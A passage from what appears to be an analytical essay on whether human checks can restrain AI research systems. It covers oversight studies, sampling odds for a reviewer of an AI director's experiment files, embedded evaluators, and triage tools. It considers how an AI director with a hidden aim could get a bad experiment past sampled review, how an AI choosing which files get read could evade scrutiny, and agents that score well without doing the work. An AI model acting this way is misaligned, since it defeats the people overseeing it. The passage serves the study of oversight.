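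Some of the restrictions in these systems would apply equally to an AI with bad aims and one that makes honest mistakes, unless it found a way around the software. AutoResearchClaw runs its experiments without network access, and the agent that writes the paper can read the record of measurements but can't change it. But these restrictions mainly protect the accuracy of the measurements and the computers outside the system, and don't determine what the AI investigates.

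A test of how well human checks restrain an AI could adapt the astrophysics project's method of planting defects. Researchers would give the AI a hidden aim, such as favouring one company's drug, and run it with each human check alone and with all of them together. They would count how often people stopped the hidden aim and how often they stopped an honest AI by mistake. Real people with other work to do would have to perform the checks. Even then, a planted aim might be easier to spot than one the AI had acquired in training.

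## Can the people in these roles know enough, keep up and refuse?

The human input in AutoResearchClaw came from a script, which can't get tired or fall behind as sceptics of human oversight expect real people to. These sceptics argue that every human role becomes nominal once an AI produces more work than people can examine. A nominal role may be worse than none, because outsiders take a signature as proof that somebody checked the work.

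### The sceptics' case

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee the programs officials use, such as those that advise judges on bail. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule a program's advice to release a defendant before trial, usually with worse results. Explaining a program's reasoning can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and people keep deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify them.

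Only seven of the documents ask for "meaningful" oversight, and none of those defines it. Green's larger complaint is that requiring human oversight makes a bad program look safe enough to adopt. When the program then causes harm, the official who approved its output takes the blame instead of the managers who bought it.

This evidence comes from officials with heavy caseloads who judge individual people, so it may not apply to a board with five weeks for each release. Not all of it is negative, since in one study Green cites, staff at a child welfare agency overrode many of a screening program's errors. Green also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment a program delivers a particular decision. That definition covers the scientist approving a file, but not a rule that people fixed before the AI started work.

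Ding and colleagues make a similar argument about research. Nearly every system they surveyed has a point where a scientist approves a hypothesis, some code or a draft. If the record shows only "accepted", nobody can tell how carefully the scientist checked the work. They consider this handoff the most likely place for a system to turn an unvalidated result into "an apparently human-verified one". They describe an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people who saw only a coding agent's output never got the agent to complete the full task. Many faults in the code could produce the same visible failure, so their feedback couldn't identify the cause. Progress resumed when they could see the code.

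At the institute, everyone could act reasonably and still approve work that only the AI has examined. The scientist might approve a proposal because the summary looks fine and the board will examine the result later. The technicians then run it because she approved it. She signs the interpretation because the run went smoothly, and the board releases the result because she has signed off twice.

### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

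But the sceptics may be describing badly designed jobs rather than a limit on what people can do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by four conditions. The overseer must have causal power, meaning she can change the system or its effects. She must have epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. She needs self-control, so that she can decide on an action and carry it out. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

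Causal power and epistemic access resemble the leverage tests of whether a person can change the outcome and has independent information. Those tests assumed self-control and good intentions, which people may lack. Sterz and colleagues warn that a job can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A reliable AI makes the job duller. If one file in 200 is dangerous and the scientist reads ten a week, she meets a dangerous one about once every 20 weeks. Training that exposes people to a system's errors helps them recognise such errors later. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't prevent ill will, but can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

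A penalty for refusing is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work, from an option that works but is unattractive, such as a button that halts a whole production line. By their standard, a scientist who would lose a grant by refusing still has causal power. The penalty affects her intentions instead, because she wants both to prevent harm and to keep the laboratory open. Their example of such a conflict is a manager who must guard against unfair hiring while inviting only the best candidates to interview.

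If she has to write a report every time she overrules the AI, she may let doubtful files through just to avoid the extra work. The institute could require written reasons for approvals as well, but with 200 files a week she would probably copy them from the AI's summary.

The first three conditions are also Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility. A scientist who signed a file she had no way of understanding therefore isn't morally responsible for the result, even if the form names her as responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls it an illusion of human control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but doesn't give them the means to prevent it.

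### Ten files out of 200

The laboratory has only ten slots a week, so the scientist could examine every experiment that ran if she spent all her reading time on proposals. Now suppose the institute buys enough robots to run all 200.

If she picks ten files at random, she has a 5% chance of reading any particular one. Suppose one bad file arrives each week and she always recognises a bad file when she reads it. Her chance of catching at least one within 14 weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. On average, she first catches one in the 20th week, after 19 bad experiments have run.

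That may be good enough if the bad files are honest mistakes that do little harm, since a sample also shows roughly how common they are. It may also deter an AI director that needs many bad experiments, if the institute would stop the whole programme after catching one. But a director that needs only one bad experiment has a 95% chance of getting it through.

The institute could instead let nothing run until she has examined it. This table gives the chance that a particular bad file runs in the week it arrives.

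| Rule for unexamined files | She recognises half of the bad files she reads | She recognises all of them |
|---|---|---|
| They go ahead | 97.5% | 95% |
| They wait | 2.5% | 0% |

Doubling the reader's skill makes little difference if unread files go ahead, because she never sees most of the bad ones. Making files wait until she has read them helps far more, even if she is mediocre. This is partly because the laboratory then runs ten experiments instead of 200, but the share of bad experiments is also lower. If one file in 200 is bad, about one in 400 of the experiments that run is bad when files wait for a mediocre reader, compared with one in 210 when unread files go ahead and the reader is perfect.

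If the AI could choose which ten files she reads, it could include its bad file. The mediocre reader would then let it through half the time, so her skill would start to matter under the waiting rule. Even so, a 50% chance of the bad file getting through is much better than a 97.5% chance.

The rule also determines whether a file she can't understand runs, as it does if unexamined work goes ahead, or stays in the pile. If unexamined work has to wait, an AI trying to get its experiments done has a reason to write files that a person can follow.

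This delays 190 files a week. After a year, nearly 9,900 are waiting, and reading them at ten a week would take 19 years, so most of the delays amount to refusals. The scientist now sets the pace of the programme, which stops when she goes on holiday. Her managers will notice the idle robots and want exceptions. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI subagent could waive the agents' waiting period, and an exception like that would give the decision back to the AI.

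A compromise is to let files run unread if they use only materials and methods from a list that people approved in advance. If 180 of the 200 qualify, she can read half of the remaining 20. Whoever writes the list then has more influence than she does. The list wouldn't catch a dangerous programme made of harmless steps, so somebody would still have to look at sequences of experiments.

Green's own remedy applies the same rule to whole systems. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The agency couldn't start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

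### Are people keeping up?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI is automating parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved". People often support this by quoting the figure that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains what the figure counts. By September, AI was completing 91.3% of the company's code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

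The other 88.1% needed three rounds or more, but the instructions could have been anything from "keep going" to a complete redesign. The figure is evidence that the AI still needs people's help, which they can withhold. That leverage will shrink as the AI needs less help. The figure doesn't show how many changes people rejected, or whether they would have noticed a harmful one. Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, write that the difficulty for laboratories is less in having people present than in keeping them meaningfully engaged with systems they can't see into.

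According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still choose what to research, judge whether an idea or a finding is worth following up, and must decide whether a system is scaled up, paused or deployed. That gives people the right to decide in three of the four roles. A count of how often they have paused something, and on whose evidence, would be a better guide to their real authority.

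Anthropic's much-quoted warning about human review is conditional and concerns code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, predicts that people will stop writing code and only review it once AI's code is as good as theirs. If they can't review as fast as the company's model Claude writes, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers spent the same hours reviewing as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. (Anthropic cautions that lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity.)

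Review can be a bottleneck only where code has to wait for it, so reviewers would lose their leverage if Anthropic let code through unread. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposal for studying how people can steer research agents, argues that calling people a bottleneck invites companies to remove them. It also objects to making people review work after the fact when they could have guided it. The researcher behind the proposal and colleagues report already struggling with a handful of agents. The researcher also reports failing to notice when agents got a good score without doing the intended work. One Anthropic employee says that on bad days, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

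Even people who keep up may not know enough to overrule the AI. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so this isn't a fair comparison of people and AI, and choosing a productive next step is a different skill from noticing that the AI is pursuing the wrong goal. Still, results like these will make it harder for a researcher to insist on her own judgement.

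### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced its arrangement with METR and compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models.

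| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Six METR staff have access like an employee's | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto but can narrowly redact | Their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
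| What they may stop | No power announced | No power announced |

Evaluators come closer than most overseers to having information that neither the company nor its AI selected. An evaluator with an employee's access can open the training logs and look for runs that a write-up left out, as Epoch AI's staff did. Evaluators with an agreed scope are in a weaker position, because the company helped decide where they may look. Neither group can read everything, so they too have to take samples. If each of METR's six staff examined ten files a week, they would cover only 60.

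Evaluators also risk less by criticising than employees do, because they don't lose a promotion when a model is late. But the company controls their access, and an evaluator who expects it to end the agreement might soften a report.

An evaluator who can't stop anything can still constrain a company through the people who read the evaluator's report. Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case and escalating a decision as forms of intervention, and they say that several people and organisations can share oversight. A director of the company might postpone a release, a customer might cancel a contract, or a government might investigate. The company may also fix a problem before the report comes out. Pfizer stopped the torcetrapib trial on the advice of its monitoring board, which could only recommend stopping.

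Suppose an evaluator has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous project and a 70% chance of publishing in time, and someone with the power to stop the project then has a 50% chance of doing so. Together, this stops 21% of dangerous projects. The scientist at the institute can veto any file, but if unexamined files go ahead, she stops at most 5% of the bad ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone with access and no veto can have more leverage than someone with a veto who sees very little.

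However, all three steps have to work. A redaction could remove the detail that would have alarmed a reader, and a delay of a few weeks could mean that the report comes out after the decision it was meant to inform. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, whereas METR has to hope that somebody acts. Dario Amodei's November proposal would add the missing authority by combining evaluators inside companies with a government power to block risky training.

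### Tools that direct attention

Another answer to the sceptics is that people needn't read everything if software can help them choose what to read. Pal and Mueller (2026) built such a tool in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* and tried it on papers by FARS, an automated research system that wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours. AIMC maps 103 of these papers by topic, colours them by review score, tracks recurring weaknesses and suggests which papers to read more closely.

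A tool of this kind that put 80% of bad files among the ten the scientist reads would help her greatly, because she would otherwise see only 5% of them. Ding and colleagues describe a large study by Straitouri and colleagues in which an AI narrowed people's options to a carefully calibrated few. The people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

But the tool may miss what the AI director missed. An automated reviewer produces both AIMC's scores and the criticisms it uses to identify weaknesses. When Pal and Mueller find that certain weaknesses are more common in low-scoring papers, they may mainly be learning what this reviewer marks down. The scores also do little to separate the papers, since about three quarters fall between 5 and 6. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that AIMC doesn't validate scientific claims and that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems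 they review. Adding more AI reviewers might not help, because Ding and colleagues point out that models with similar training can make the same mistake with high confidence.

Anthropic has better evidence that a model can catch what people miss. Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. But Anthropic presents these bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so the test is weak evidence of how well Claude finds bugs in code that Claude wrote.

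A tool that shares the AI director's blind spots can leave the scientist worse off than having no tool. Suppose the tool selects all ten files she reads, and flags only 2% of the bad files of a kind that the director also fails to recognise. If she chose ten files at random, she would see 5% of them. Keeping half of her reading for random files would give every file at least a 2.5% chance of being read, which isn't much protection. A tool from another developer, or a simple rule that holds any order for certain organisms, would at least have different blind spots.

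The harm from a shared blind spot also depends on what happens to the files she doesn't read. If they run anyway, a dangerous file that the tool overlooks runs without anyone having seen it. If they wait and the tool chooses which ten she reads next, she will read a dangerous file that the tool rates as promising before it can run.
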